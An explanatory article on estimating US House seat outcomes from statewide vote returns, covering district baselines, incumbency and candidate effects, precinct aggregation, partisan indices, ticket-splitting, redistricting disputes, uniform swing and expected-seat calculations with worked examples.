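# Predicting congressional seats from statewide election results: incumbency, candidate quality and moderate candidates

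## Why statewide votes are used to predict House seats

All 435 voting members of the United States House of Representatives stand for election every two years. To predict how many seats a party will win, analysts often start with votes cast for other offices. They take a statewide race, such as the one for president, governor or US senator, add up its votes within each congressional district, and see which party led there. The number of districts where a party led is a first prediction of its House seats.

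The way Americans elect House members gives reasons to predict seats from statewide votes, even though using each district's own House results would seem simpler.

*Apportionment and Redistricting Process for the U.S. House of Representatives* (Eckman, 2021) distinguishes apportionment, which divides the seats among the fifty states after each ten-yearly census, from redistricting, in which the states draw the districts. Each state gets seats according to its population, with a minimum of one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Election Policy Fundamentals* (2024), all House members have been elected from single-member districts only since 1971, following a 1967 law; before that, some states elected several members from one district or chose their entire delegation statewide.

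In nearly every state, the candidate with the most votes wins the seat, even without a majority. Protect Democracy's *Towards Proportional Representation* (2023) contrasts this winner-take-all rule with the proportional systems more common in other democracies, where parties receive seats roughly in line with their votes. Under winner-take-all, the number of seats a party wins depends on where its voters live as well as how many it has. In 2012, Democratic House candidates won 48.3 percent of the national vote to the Republicans' 46.9 percent, but Democrats won 46.2 percent of the seats, according to the tables in Brookings' *Congressional Elections*.

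In a statewide race, every voter in the state chooses among the same candidates, and district lines don't affect who wins. Not every state has a statewide race every year. Ballotpedia's *Election Analysis Hub, 2026* (2026) lists 36 of the 50 governorships and 33 of the 100 Senate seats as up for election in 2026, along with all 435 House seats. The presidential race is the only one with the same two major-party candidates on the ballot nationwide.

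### Vote share, margin and the district baseline

A party's *vote share* is its percentage of the votes cast for the two major parties, the Democrats and the Republicans. The *margin* is the winner's vote share minus the loser's. Suppose that in one House district the Democrat receives 156,000 votes, the Republican 144,000 and minor candidates 12,000. The Democrat has 156,000 of the 300,000 major-party votes, a vote share of 52 percent, and the margin is four points. If 3,000 people switch from the Republican to the Democrat, the Democratic share rises to 53 percent and the Republican share falls to 47, so the margin grows to six points. In general, a winner with vote share *v* has a margin of *v* − (100 − *v*), or 2*v* − 100, so each point added to *v* adds two to the margin.

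Journalists usually report margins, while political scientists usually work in vote shares. This causes confusion because a five-point effect on vote share can be twice as large as a five-point effect on the margin.

*Seat share* is the percentage of seats a party wins. A party that wins five of the eight seats in the invented state has a seat share of 62.5 percent. *Swing* is the change in a party's vote share from one election to another. If the Democrats fall from 52 percent to 49 percent in the district above, the swing is three points against them and they lose the seat. An *open seat* is a district where no incumbent (sitting member) is running.

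Forecasters most want to know the *district baseline*, the vote share a party could expect in a district with no incumbent and typical candidates on both sides. No election measures it directly, because real candidates are never quite typical, so analysts have to choose whether to estimate it from House results or statewide results.

### Why past House results mislead

Some House seats have no contest between the parties. On 24 March 2026, Ballotpedia's *U.S. House elections without a Democratic or Republican candidate, 2026* (2026) counted 27 races without a Republican and two without a Democrat. The count was provisional because some states were still accepting candidates. These races were unevenly spread, with five of the 27 in Massachusetts, which has only nine districts. In California and Washington, the top two finishers in the primary advance to November whatever their party, so two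 Democrats can face each other. A Democratic vote share of 100 percent in such a district doesn't show how many Republicans live there. Some unopposed races have no recorded vote, so Brookings has to leave those districts out of its national percentages.

When a party runs unopposed, researchers usually guess what its vote share would have been in a contested race. *Theoretical Foundations and Empirical Evaluations of Partisan Fairness in District-Based Democracies* (Katz, King and Rosenblatt 2018) assigns the unopposed party 75 percent and reports that this choice made no material difference to its results. Under this rule, a district with no Republican candidate is recorded as 25 percent Republican, whether a Republican would have received 40 percent or 12. Such errors can average out across the hundreds of state legislative elections in that study, but they are less likely to do so in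 a forecast for a single state.

The party missing from more races also changes between elections. In early March 2026, three races lacked a Democrat, compared with 40 at the same point in the 2024 cycle, according to Ballotpedia's *U.S. House races see Democrats in more contests than Republicans* (2026). Running candidates in more races raises the Democratic House vote, and anyone who computes a swing from the raw totals will mistake those extra votes for voters switching parties.

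When both parties contest a House seat, the result usually reflects support for the candidates as well as for their parties. In 2024, by Brookings' count, 387 House members sought another term and 371 won. Incumbents are better known than their challengers and tend to have more money, and they win some votes that would otherwise go to the other party. Their own party may well lose those votes when they retire, as 46 members did that year.

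Alaska has only one House seat, so its presidential and House races share an electorate and their results can be compared directly. Inside Elections' *Baseline*, an index from a US election forecaster, estimates the share of the vote a typical Democrat or Republican would receive in each place. In 2024 Mary Peltola, then Alaska's Democratic House member, ran 5.1 points ahead of the Democratic estimate (in shares of all votes, minor parties included), while Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for president, ran 2.2 points behind it. Judging Alaska by Peltola's vote instead of Harris's would make the state look about seven points more Democratic. One race isn't enough to tell how much of the gap came from holding office and how much from Peltola herself, but neither part would carry over to the next Democratic candidate.

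When a state redraws its map, a new district may combine pieces of three or four old ones and have no election history of its own. An analyst could try to reconstruct one from old House votes in each precinct, the smallest area for which officials report results, but the precincts will have voted on different candidates. Suppose a new district in the invented state joins precincts where a well-liked Republican incumbent won 65 percent with precincts where a Democrat ran unopposed. The combined total would mix results from separate races with different candidates. Jowei Chen, a political scientist who testifies in redistricting cases, argues in *Expert Report of Jowei Chen, Ph.D* (2017) that weak challengers, lopsided spending, scandals and incumbency are all specific to a district as currently drawn, and would have been different under other lines.

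### What statewide races offer instead

Statewide races largely avoid these difficulties because both parties nearly always field a candidate and no House incumbent is running in them. Every precinct also chooses among the same candidates, so an analyst can add up the precinct results for any district, including a proposed one.

Candidates for governor or president also have personal strengths, and many are incumbents, but Chen argues that their peculiarities are "equally present in all precincts across the state." If a Democratic governor is four points more popular than an ordinary Democrat, she raises the party's share by about four points in all eight districts of the invented state. Her vote overstates Democratic strength everywhere, but it still shows which districts are more Democratic than others, and subtracting about four points from every district corrects the overstatement. House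 results would need a different correction for each district.

Katz and colleagues describe a pattern in American elections and those of most other countries: the positions of districts relative to one another stay very stable from one election to the next, while the overall swing is volatile and hard to predict. Statewide races capture these relative positions well. However, a statewide candidate's appeal is not equally present in every district. A candidate may do especially well near home, or with a group of voters concentrated in a few districts, and the resulting error does not cancel out. Analysts also disagree about whether to discard House results altogether. Inside Elections keeps them in its index alongside the statewide races.

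Chen considers party registration, which many states record, a worse guide than statewide votes. Many people who reliably support one party never register with it or are still registered with the other. In Pennsylvania, the Republican share of registered voters had been well below the Republican share of votes.

Pennsylvania also shows how well the method can work. Chen added up the votes from the 2008 and 2010 statewide races within each of the 18 districts the state adopted in 2011. Republicans led in 13 of them, and those same 13 districts elected Republicans in 2012, 2014 and 2016. This was an easy test, because the legislators who drew the map could use the same precinct results and had good reason to avoid close districts.

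One reason to trust these predictions is that fewer districts now split their vote between the parties. According to Brookings, 190 of the 435 districts backed a presidential candidate of one party and a House candidate of the other in 1984, but only 16 did in 2024. Assigning each House seat to the party that won the district's presidential vote would therefore have been wrong for about 44 percent of seats in 1984 and fewer than 4 percent in 2024. Those error rates are based on presidential votes cast on the same day as the House votes, so they understate the error of a forecast made in advance.

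### Who relies on these predictions

Chen reports that legislators commonly judge a draft map by the results of past statewide races, and names North Carolina and Wisconsin as examples. People who challenge maps in court use the same votes. Chen wrote his analysis for the voters challenging Pennsylvania's map, which the state's Supreme Court struck down in January 2018. Judges in such cases often have to evaluate districts in which nobody has yet voted, so some prediction is unavoidable. Forecasters need baselines before they can rate individual races, and parties need them to decide where to recruit candidates and spend money. PlanScore's *Unified District Model* (2025), a public tool, predicts House results on a new map from the presidential vote and can adjust for the incumbents who would run in it.

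States normally redraw their districts once a decade, after the census, but in July 2025 President Donald Trump urged Republicans to do it early. Texas went first, and California, which Democrats control, responded with a map meant to offset the Texan one. In April 2026 the US Supreme Court weakened the Voting Rights Act's protection of districts with large minority populations, and several Southern states then redrew their maps too. By the time the lines were settled, nine states had new districts and about one in ten potential voters nationwide was in a different district from 2024, according to ABC News' *9 states have new US House districts for the midterm elections* (2026). Republicans stood to gain up to nine seats on balance if every new district voted as its designers intended. Neither party could look up how the new districts had voted for the House before. After the November election,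 *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?* (Rakich, 2026) examined whether the maps had worked.

A statewide vote, even when added up by district, omits four things that affect who wins a House seat. The vote comes from an earlier election, and voters may have shifted since. Between 2016 and 2018, the Democrats' national House vote share rose by five points. The statewide vote also doesn't reflect the support House incumbents attract, although most districts have one on the ballot, or show whether the parties have nominated strong or weak House candidates. Finally, some districts differ from the statewide pattern for local reasons or move away from it over time. Brookings tracked the districts that kept their boundaries and had candidates from both parties in 2016 and 2018, and found that the Democratic share fell by 6.9 points in one and rose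 by 17.5 in another. Incumbents and candidates account for some of that spread, but a statewide vote doesn't contain enough information to separate their effects from the rest.

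## Turning statewide results into a baseline for each district

Very few states publish their results by congressional district, so analysts usually have to calculate the district totals themselves. *It's here*, from The Downballot, an elections newsletter that calculates the presidential vote in all 435 districts, describes gathering precinct returns from hundreds of counties, some of which don't post them online. An analyst then assigns every precinct to a district, adds up each party's votes there, and divides one party's total by the two parties' combined total. The hardest of these steps is assigning the precincts, because their boundaries change between elections and new district lines can cut through old precincts.

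### Adding up the precincts

Inside Elections' *Methodology* explains how the firm fitted results from 753 elections between 2016 and 2022 into the current districts. Its analysts first laid district maps over precinct maps, but the lines often failed to align where districts were densely packed or oddly shaped. They then switched to census blocks, which are generally smaller than precincts. A new congressional map almost always comes with a file listing each block's district, so once the analysts had worked out which blocks made up a precinct, they could look up the districts those blocks were assigned to.

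Redistricting Data Hub's *West Virginia 2024 General Election Results Disaggregated to the 2020 Block* (2026) goes further by spreading each precinct's votes across its blocks. An analyst can then total the votes in each district of any map, including one that nobody has adopted. The block figures are estimates, since election officials don't count votes by block.

Some precincts lie in two districts. Inside Elections uses the example of Novi Precinct 14 in Michigan, which is split between the 6th and 11th districts. In the 2022 governor's race, voters there cast 531 votes for the Democrat, Gretchen Whitmer, and 220 for the Republican, Tudor Dixon. House ballots in the same election differed by district, so the House results show that 40 percent of the precinct's Democratic House votes and 49 percent of its Republican ones came from the part in the 6th. Inside Elections applies those percentages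 to the governor's race, which puts 212 of Whitmer's votes and about 108 of Dixon's in the 6th, and 319 of Whitmer's and about 112 of Dixon's in the 11th. Whitmer's vote share is then 66 percent in the 6th district's part of the precinct and 74 percent in the 11th's.

That method needs a House election held on the same lines. For older elections, Inside Elections divides a split precinct's votes evenly among its districts, while other analysts divide them by land area or estimate the split by eye from a map. The firm compared its totals with those from other methods and found that they differed by about two points or less even in most of the worst cases. A two-point difference can change which party appears to have led in a close district. Kamala Harris carried Ohio's 13th by 183 votes in 2024, and The Downballot could be sure of it only because state officials supplied exact figures for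 the two counties that the district shares with other districts.

Absentee ballots cause a similar problem where counties report them only as a countywide total. For Alabama, the University of Florida Election Lab divides each candidate's absentee votes among precincts in proportion to the candidate's reported votes in each precinct. If a candidate got 2 percent of her precinct votes in one precinct, the lab assigns 2 percent of her absentee votes there too. The estimate will be inaccurate if absentee voting is much more common in some precincts than in others, but this matters only in counties split between districts.

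### The invented state

Suppose an analyst has done this work for the invented state, using its latest race for governor. The second column of the table shows the vote share of Party A's candidate in each of the eight districts.

| District | Party A's share for governor | Difference from the average | Share for a typical candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | +20 | 69 |
| 2 | 64 | +12 | 61 |
| 3 | 54 | +2 | 51 |
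| 4 | 51 | −1 | 48 |
| 5 | 49 | −3 | 46 |
| 6 | 47 | −5 | 44 |
| 7 | 42 | −10 | 39 |
| 8 | 37 | −15 | 34 |
| Average | 52 | 0 | 49 |

Party A leads in four districts, so the first prediction is four seats. But if its candidate for governor was unusually appealing and ran three points ahead of a typical Party A candidate everywhere, each district's baseline is three points lower, as in the last column. Party A then loses its lead in District 4 and leads in only three districts.

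The third column is the same under either assumption, which is why many analysts store baselines as differences from the state or national average. They can then add the statewide share they expect at the next election. If that share is *V* and a district's difference is *d*, the district's expected share is *V* + *d*. District 4, with a difference of −1, goes to Party A only when *V* is above 51.

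The average in the bottom row differs slightly from the candidate's statewide share because districts cast different numbers of votes. If Districts 1 and 2 each cast 250,000 major-party votes and the other six cast 300,000, the candidate's statewide share is 51.3 percent instead of 52. Katz, King and Rosenblatt (2021) point out in *The Essential Role of Statistical Inference in Evaluating Electoral Systems* that the two figures agree when turnout is unrelated to how districts vote. Where one party's strongholds have low turnout, treating the figures as interchangeable puts an error in every district's baseline.

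A three-point advantage also may not be spread evenly. Suppose the candidate ran eight points ahead in Districts 3, 4 and 5, where she had spent her career, and no better than a typical candidate elsewhere. Her advantage still averages three points across the eight districts, but the baselines in those three are 46, 43 and 41, and Party A leads in only two districts. If the same eight points had come in Districts 1, 2 and 8, Party A would still lead in four. So an analyst who knows the candidate's exact average advantage still can't tell whether the baseline is two, three or four seats without knowing where the extra votes came from.

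### Governors who mislead

Real governors can be much less typical than this. In 2018 Charlie Baker, the Republican governor of Massachusetts, won re-election with about two-thirds of the vote, while Democrats won all nine of the state's House seats. Larry Hogan, the Republican governor of Maryland, won a second term the same year with about 55 percent, while Democrats won seven of the state's eight seats. Both men were moderates in states that strongly favor Democrats, but we can't tell from their victories alone how many votes they gained by being moderate.

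In Massachusetts' 9th District, Baker received 74 percent of the vote, while Inside Elections estimates that a typical Republican would receive 41.3 percent. Democrats won the district by about 18 points in both the 2020 presidential race and the 2022 House race. A baseline taken from Baker's race would have made a fairly safe Democratic seat look like one of the most Republican in the country.

Subtracting Baker's personal appeal from his vote is harder than subtracting three points in the invented state. The correction in the 9th would be about 33 points, so a 10 percent error in it would shift the baseline by more than three points. The same correction also couldn't apply everywhere, because a Republican who would normally get 70 percent in a town could not gain another 33 points. A landslide like this shrinks the differences between places, which are the most useful information from a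 statewide race.

Smaller gaps between offices are common. In 2018, Democrats captured several House districts that voted for Republican governors on the same ballot, according to Sabato's Crystal Ball, the University of Virginia's election newsletter. In North Carolina in 2024, Donald Trump won by three points while the Democratic candidates for governor and lieutenant governor won by fifteen and two, according to Jacobson (2025), in *The 2024 Presidential and Congressional Elections*. The margins for president and governor differed by 18 points, or nine points of vote share, in the same election. A weak opponent can produce such a gap as easily as a strong winner can. The Republican nominee for governor, Mark Robinson, had lost much of his support in a scandal over old online posts.

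### Which office to use

Most analysts begin with the presidential race. It attracts the most voters, and because it is national, they can use it to compare a district in Ohio with one in Texas. But presidential candidates have unusual personal appeal, which may be concentrated in certain places. Jacobson, a political scientist, estimates that the swing to Trump between 2020 and 2024 was 8.7 points larger in the most Hispanic district than in the least Hispanic one. He finds that Trump's new support among Black and Hispanic voters had not so far extended to other Republican candidates.

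In New Jersey's 9th District, for example, Joe Biden won 59–40 in 2020 and Trump won 49–48 in 2024, by The Downballot's figures, but the Democratic House candidate, Nellie Pou, won 51–46 the same day Trump did. Two years later, the largest Democratic gains in House races came in heavily Hispanic districts, according to an Inside Elections analysis quoted in Political Wire's *The 30 House Districts That Shifted the Most in 2026* (2026). Hispanic voters had moved 30 points toward the Democrats since 2024, compared with 15 points for all voters. That fits the idea that Trump's 2024 vote exaggerated Republican strength in these districts, although many of these voters may have changed their minds about the party.

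Senate results tend to resemble presidential ones. *All Politics Is Now National* reports a correlation of 0.91 between Senate and presidential margins across the states that elected senators in 2024. If the correlation were 1, either margin could be calculated exactly from the other. Pew Research Center's *Democrats Won Senate Races in 10 States Trump Carried in 2024* (2026) found that no state in 2016 chose a senator from one party and a president from the other. In 2024, 12 percent of Senate races split this way.

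Most voters know less about candidates for treasurer or auditor, so they are more likely to vote by party. This makes results for minor offices useful for estimating a typical candidate's share, but some of these offices also have popular incumbents. William Galvin, the Massachusetts secretary of the commonwealth, won 65 percent in the 9th District in 2018, when he was elected to a seventh term. That was the best Democratic result in any race that Inside Elections counted there, and the same voters gave Baker 74 percent.

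In some states, no single statewide race provides a good baseline. In *Implementing partisan symmetry*, DeFord, Dhamankar and colleagues (2020) had three statewide races from Utah in 2016 and considered none of them an especially clean measure of party support. The Democratic candidates for governor and senator were weak. In the presidential race, Evan McMullin, a conservative independent, took so many votes that the pattern across the state looked quite different from the patterns in the other two races.

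### Averaging several races

Candidates' individual strengths and weaknesses differ from race to race, so averaging several races partly cancels them out. Suppose the invented state also voted for president, senator, attorney general and treasurer, and Party A's average district shares in those races were 49, 48, 50 and 49 percent. Including the 52 percent from the governor's race, the five-race average is 49.6 percent. The governor's appeal now inflates the estimate by 0.6 points instead of three, and Party A no longer leads in District 4.

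Inside Elections limits the effect of extreme results on its index, Baseline, by using a *trimmed mean*, an average that leaves out each party's highest and lowest values. In the invented state, this removes the 52 and the 48 and gives 49.3. In Massachusetts' 9th, it removes Baker's and Galvin's races. In an average of fourteen races, including one that was 33 points above the rest would raise the result by more than two points.

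Baseline combines all contested federal and statewide races from the last four election cycles with the district's own House races. For the 9th, it gives a typical Democrat 56.1 percent and a typical Republican 41.3, a Democratic margin of 14.8 points. That is about three points less Democratic than the district's most recent presidential and House results. But including House races brings back some of the problem with incumbents, because if the same popular member has run in all four cycles, trimming removes at most one of that member's best results.

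Four cycles include good and bad years for both parties. Democrats won the national House vote by 8.6 points in 2018 and lost it by 2.8 in 2022, and Baseline relies on such years balancing out. It is also slow to reflect lasting change, since each election stays in the average for eight years. When the firm updated the index in 2025, 254 districts moved toward the Republicans and 166 toward the Democrats (Roll Call, 2025).

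The Cook Partisan Voting Index, probably the most widely quoted measure of this kind, uses only presidential votes. The Cook Political Report's *A State Trump Won by 13 Points* describes it as comparing each state's and district's presidential vote with the nation's. The 2025 edition uses the 2020 and 2024 elections and gives more weight to 2024, according to *Charlie Cook Releases the New House PVIs*.

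Suppose Harris received 52 percent of a district's major-party vote in 2024 and Biden received 54 percent in 2020. By Jacobson's figures, Harris had 49.2 percent nationally and Biden 52.3, so the district was 2.8 points more Democratic than the country in 2024 and 1.7 points more in 2020. If 2024 counts for three-quarters of the score and 2020 for one-quarter, the score is 0.75 × 2.8 + 0.25 × 1.7 = 2.525, which rounds to D+3.

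Cook's scores and Inside Elections' look alike but measure different things. On Cook's index, D+3 means the Democratic vote share in a district is three points above the national share, which equals six points of margin. On Inside Elections' Baseline, D+14.8 means a Democratic margin of 14.8 points within the district, with no comparison to the nation. Subtracting the national vote removes from Cook's score the effect of a good or bad year for a party, along with any personal appeal that a presidential candidate has equally in every district. It doesn't remove appeal confined to some districts, such as Trump's in 2024, and averaging only two elections does little to reduce that effect.

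Dave's Redistricting, a free website for drawing maps, also offers a composite of several statewide races. Users can switch from the composite to a single race and see whether a district changes color.

### How closely House votes follow presidential votes

All these methods assume that people who vote for a party's statewide candidates will generally vote for its House candidates too. Americans split their tickets, choosing different parties for different offices, much less than they used to. Jacobson compared House and presidential votes by district in every election since 2000. The table gives his results for selected presidential years.

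| Year | Correlation of House and presidential votes | Districts won by different parties |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.803 | 87 |
| 2008 | 0.851 | 83 |
| 2016 | 0.950 | 35 |
| 2020 | 0.987 | 16 |
| 2024 | 0.987 | 16 |

In two large surveys from 2024, 95 percent of voters chose the same party for president and for the House. Sixteen districts split, with 13 voting for Trump and a Democratic House member and three voting for Harris and a Republican. Trump carried 230 districts, and Republicans won 220 seats. Predicting each seat from its district's presidential vote would therefore have been wrong in 16 districts but overestimated the Republican total by only ten, because the three Republican wins in Harris districts offset three of the Democratic wins in Trump districts.

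House and presidential votes can be highly correlated even when the presidential vote is a poor guide to who wins each seat. If every Democratic House candidate had run five points ahead of Harris, the correlation would have been the same, but predictions based on the presidential vote would have been wrong in many more districts. The correlation is also raised considerably by lopsided districts, where both votes heavily favor the same party and a few points don't change who wins.

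The size of the gap between the two votes is more informative. In seats that both parties contested, the average difference between the presidential and House margins was 8.7 points in 2016, 4.6 in 2020 and 4.2 in 2024, according to Split Ticket's *What Was the 2024 Congressional Popular Vote?* (2025). A 4.2-point difference in margin is about two points of vote share, which is still enough to change the winner in the closest districts.

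These gaps largely offset one another in the national total. After estimating how uncontested districts would have voted, Split Ticket found that House Republicans' national margin was only half a point better than Trump's in 2024, compared with 3.5 points in 2016. Many House Democrats ran more than ten points ahead of Harris in city districts that had moved toward Trump, while slightly more voters elsewhere supported Harris and a Republican for the House. A forecaster who looked only at the national figures would wrongly conclude that ticket-splitting had almost disappeared.

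PlanScore estimates the relationship between presidential and House vote share from elections between 2011 and 2024. When its model ignores incumbency, each additional point of presidential vote share goes with 1.03 points of House vote share, with a plausible range of 0.98 to 1.08. The model predicts that a Democratic House candidate would get about 59.9 percent in a district where the Democratic presidential candidate got 60 percent, and about 44.5 percent in one where the presidential candidate got 45 percent. The model also allows the overall House vote to vary from one election to the next, typically by about three points.

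That level moved a long way between 2024 and 2026. Democrats won the national House vote by roughly 14 points in 2026, after Harris had lost the presidential vote by 1.5, and in the 411 races with candidates from both parties, the margin shifted by an average of 14.8 points from 2024. CBS News' *Democrats have now flipped over 40 House seats* (2026) noted that some of the flipped seats had once been deeply Republican. Since only three Republicans had won Harris districts in 2024, most of these gains probably came in places Trump had carried, though redrawn lines complicate the comparison.

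The Senate results moved the same way. Democrats won in ten states that Trump had carried, so 29 percent of the year's 35 Senate races didn't match the state's presidential vote, the highest rate Pew Research Center had found since 2006. Because people cast the two votes two years apart, a national swing of seven points of vote share would produce many mismatches even if everyone voted a straight ticket each time. A baseline from 2024 could rank districts correctly and still give the wrong winner in dozens of them, unless the forecaster added the swing.

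### The dispute over substituting one election for another

Judges and scholars have disagreed about how much a statewide vote can show about districts. In *Vieth v. Jubelirer* (2004), Democratic voters asked the US Supreme Court to strike down Pennsylvania's congressional map and proposed using statewide races to show that their party had majority support. Justice Antonin Scalia rejected the idea in an opinion joined by three other justices, one short of a majority. He observed that in Pennsylvania's statewide races in 2000, Democrats received more votes for president and auditor general, while Republicans received more for senator, attorney general and treasurer. He also argued that a statewide majority would establish a majority in district contests only if party affiliation alone determined how people vote, and that it plainly doesn't.

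Jacobson counted 60 districts that split between the parties in the year Scalia was writing, nearly four times as many as in 2024. Scalia's second argument is therefore somewhat weaker in practice now. His first has held up better, as North Carolina's 2024 results show.

Political scientists and mathematicians had a similar argument in 2021 that grew out of a disagreement over how to measure the fairness of district maps. DeFord and colleagues had generated 100,000 possible congressional maps for each of several states and counted the seats each party would win under each one. They used US Senate votes instead of House votes to avoid uncontested races and the uneven effects of incumbency.

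DeFord and colleagues used the example of Utah, where both parties contested all four House seats in 2016. Republican voters in the 3rd District chose Jason Chaffetz, a hard-line conservative, while those in the 4th chose Mia Love, a Black Republican outspoken about racial inequality. The researchers argued that if a new map moved some of Love's voters into Chaffetz's district, nobody could be sure that they would still vote Republican. The Senate race drew almost exactly as many votes as the four House races combined, about 1.1 million, and offered every voter the same candidates.

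Katz and colleagues called this substitution a "data bait and switch." They objected that voters split tickets, that candidates differ in appeal, that turnout varies by district, and that a new map changes where incumbents run and which seats go uncontested. They accepted statewide returns as a measure of underlying party support that can be one input to a statistical model, but not as a replacement for results from the House elections being studied. PlanScore's model follows this approach by starting from the presidential vote and using past House results to estimate how presidential votes translate into House votes.

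DeFord, Dhamankar and colleagues (2021) replied to that criticism in *Implementing Partisan Symmetry*. They defended the use of a fixed set of past votes on practical grounds. Mapmakers have only past elections to work with when they adopt a map, and the parties to a dispute are unlikely to agree on any sophisticated method of predicting future ones. They added that several elections are better than one, and that anyone who combines them should also look at each separately.

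The two groups were partly answering different questions. An analyst comparing thousands of possible maps needs votes that don't depend on where the district lines are, such as those from a statewide race. Someone forecasting the next House election has to predict how people will vote given the actual House candidates, and for that purpose Katz and colleagues have the better argument. Their complaint about split tickets is weaker than the phrase "bait and switch" suggests, since the correlation between House and presidential votes had already reached 0.987 by 2020. But their points about candidates and incumbents still apply in close districts, where an error of two or three points is enough to change the predicted winner.

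The advice to examine races one at a time is useful to forecasters too. In the invented state, assuming the differences between districts are the same in every race, Party A leads in three districts on the votes for president, attorney general and treasurer, and in four on the vote for governor. On the vote for senator, it leads in only two and ties in District 3. The five-race average puts it ahead in three districts and hides this variation. Party A leads in the fourth district only on the governor's vote, so a forecaster should want to know why its candidate for governor did so well before counting that seat.

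## Turning district baselines into expected seats

A party can win different numbers of seats with the same statewide vote share, depending on how its votes are spread across districts. Suppose Party A averages 52 percent across the invented state's eight districts. If it received exactly 52 percent in every district, it would win all eight seats. With the spread in the governor's race, from 72 percent in District 1 to 37 percent in District 8, it leads in four districts. If it received 67 percent in one district and just under 50 percent in each of the other seven, it would win only one seat.

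The same votes can give a party a lead in more or fewer districts depending on where the lines are drawn. *Quantifying Gerrymandering in Ohio* (Herschlag, Mattingly and Zhou, 2026) adds up the precinct results of Ohio's 2018 race for governor under the three congressional maps the state has adopted since the 2020 census. The Democrat, who received 47.92 percent of the major-party vote statewide, led in four of the 15 districts on the 2021 map, five on the 2022 map and three on the 2025 map.

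If every district casts the same number of votes, a party with less than half the vote can win anywhere from no seats to a seat share of up to twice its vote share. It wins none if it falls short in every district, and it wins the most if it takes some districts with barely half the vote and gets no votes in the rest. A party with 35 percent of the vote could therefore win up to about 70 percent of the seats. Real voters are never distributed so efficiently, and in some states the true range is much narrower.

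### Why Massachusetts Republicans win no seats

Republican candidates for president and senator often receive between 30 and 40 percent of the vote in Massachusetts, but by 2018 the party had not won a House seat there since 1994. In *Locating the representational baseline*, Duchin, Gladkova and colleagues (2018) asked whether this was because of gerrymandering, which means drawing district lines to help one party, or because no one could have drawn a district that Republicans would win.

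They used 13 presidential and Senate elections from 2000 to 2016 and at first ignored geography, so a "district" could combine towns from anywhere in the state. They ranked the towns by Republican margin per resident and added them one at a time, starting with the most Republican, until the party's combined lead disappeared. If the towns added by then had too few people to fill a district, no Republican district was possible.

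In 2000, George W. Bush received 35.2 percent of the major-party vote in Massachusetts but carried only 31 of its 351 towns. The most populous group of towns in which he led overall had 426,304 residents, but a district needed about 705,000, one-ninth of the state's population. Bush would therefore have lost all nine districts on any map made from whole towns. Duchin and colleagues found the same result in five of the 13 elections they studied, including the 2008 Senate race, in which the Republican won 32 percent.

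Republicans won no seats because their vote was spread too evenly. If every town is 35 percent Republican, every possible district is too, and the party loses them all. In 2016 Donald Trump received 35.3 percent, almost the same as Bush in 2000, but his support varied more from town to town. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, was about 13 points, compared with 9 in 2000. That was enough variation to draw two Trump districts from whole towns, or three from whole precincts. In artificial elections with the Republican average fixed at about 35 percent, the number of possible Republican seats rose steadily as the spread increased.

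Geography made things harder still, because a real district has to be connected and the towns most favorable to Bush were scattered across nearly the whole state. The researchers also calculated a clustering score, which is close to 0.5 when each party's voters are distributed at random and approaches 1 when the two parties' voters live entirely apart. Massachusetts scored 0.51 in 2000 and 0.53 in 2016.

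Political scientists more often worry about the opposite problem, a party whose voters are so concentrated that it wins a few districts by huge margins and wastes votes it needed elsewhere. That hurts a party with around half the vote, but a party with a third of the vote needs some concentration because it can only win where it has a local majority. *On measuring two-party partisan bias in unbalanced states* (2020) points out that Maryland's average vote was similar to that of Massachusetts, but Maryland elected one Republican in every election under its 2011 map.

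Researchers disagree about whether geography shuts Massachusetts Republicans out of the House. *Asymmetry in Political Geography and Compactness in Districting* (2021) reports simulated maps on which they could expect an average of 1.8 seats. The answer depends heavily on which votes an analyst uses. The impossibility proof covers only five elections, and applying the same method to the 2012 Senate race, which the Republican Scott Brown lost with 46 percent of the vote, yields enough Republican territory for seven districts.

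### Uniform swing

A forecaster usually has baselines from past elections and an estimate of how the party will do next time. The simplest way to combine them is *uniform swing*, which assumes that every district moves by the same number of points. The forecaster adds the expected swing to each baseline and counts the districts above 50 percent.

With typical candidates, Party A averages 49 percent in the invented state and leads in Districts 1, 2 and 3. A three-point swing toward Party A raises its average to 52 and lifts District 4 from 48 to 51, which adds a fourth seat. Another two points lift District 5 to 51 and add a fifth. But a swing of nearly ten points could gain Party A nothing, because it wins the same two seats at any average between 38 and 48.

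Uniform swing predicts seat totals well. Katz and colleagues tested it on 646 state legislative elections, using each district's previous result and the swing that actually occurred. The median error in seat share was zero, and half of the predictions fell between 2.5 percentage points too high and 2.1 points too low. The errors were no larger when the swing was large. But a forecaster would also have to predict the swing, which is harder. In the US House, an error of 2.5 points would be about 11 seats.

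News organizations use the same procedure nationally. Axios' *The math behind a Democratic wave — or a GOP upset* (2026) started from the 2024 presidential vote in the districts drawn for 2026. With no swing, Republicans would win 236 seats and Democrats 199. A national Democratic lead of about six points would give Democrats a 221–214 majority, and a shift of about ten points in the margin toward Democrats from 2024 would give them a 230–205 majority. If Republicans ran five points ahead of Trump, they would win 253 seats.

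Districts never all swing by the same amount, so uniform swing is a poor way to judge individual candidates. It also treats a party expected to get 50.1 percent of the vote as certain to win and one expected to get 49.9 percent as certain to lose. Most forecasters deal with this by estimating each party's probability of winning instead.

### The expected number of seats

In the random version of uniform swing, each district gets the common swing plus an error of its own. The error represents everything the baseline leaves out, such as a local scandal or an unusually good candidate. The forecaster then calculates the probability that the party's share *v* exceeds 50 percent in each district and adds up the probabilities:

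Expected seats = P(*v*₁ > 50) + P(*v*₂ > 50) + … + P(*v*ₙ > 50)

The formula works because a district contributes either one seat or none, so its average contribution is the party's probability of winning it. A district that the party would win in 60 elections out of 100 contributes 0.6 seats on average.

The table applies the formula to the invented state, assuming no incumbents are running and Party A is expected to average 52 percent. The errors follow a normal distribution with an illustrative standard deviation of four points. Dividing a district's distance from 50 percent by four gives the number of standard deviations, which a normal distribution table converts into a probability.

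| District | Expected share | Distance from 50 | Standard deviations | Chance that Party A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | +22 | +5.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 64 | +14 | +3.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 54 | +4 | +1.00 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 51 | +1 | +0.25 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 49 | −1 | −0.25 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 47 | −3 | −0.75 | 0.23 |
| 7 | 42 | −8 | −2.00 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 37 | −13 | −3.25 | 0.00 |
| Total | | | | 4.09 |

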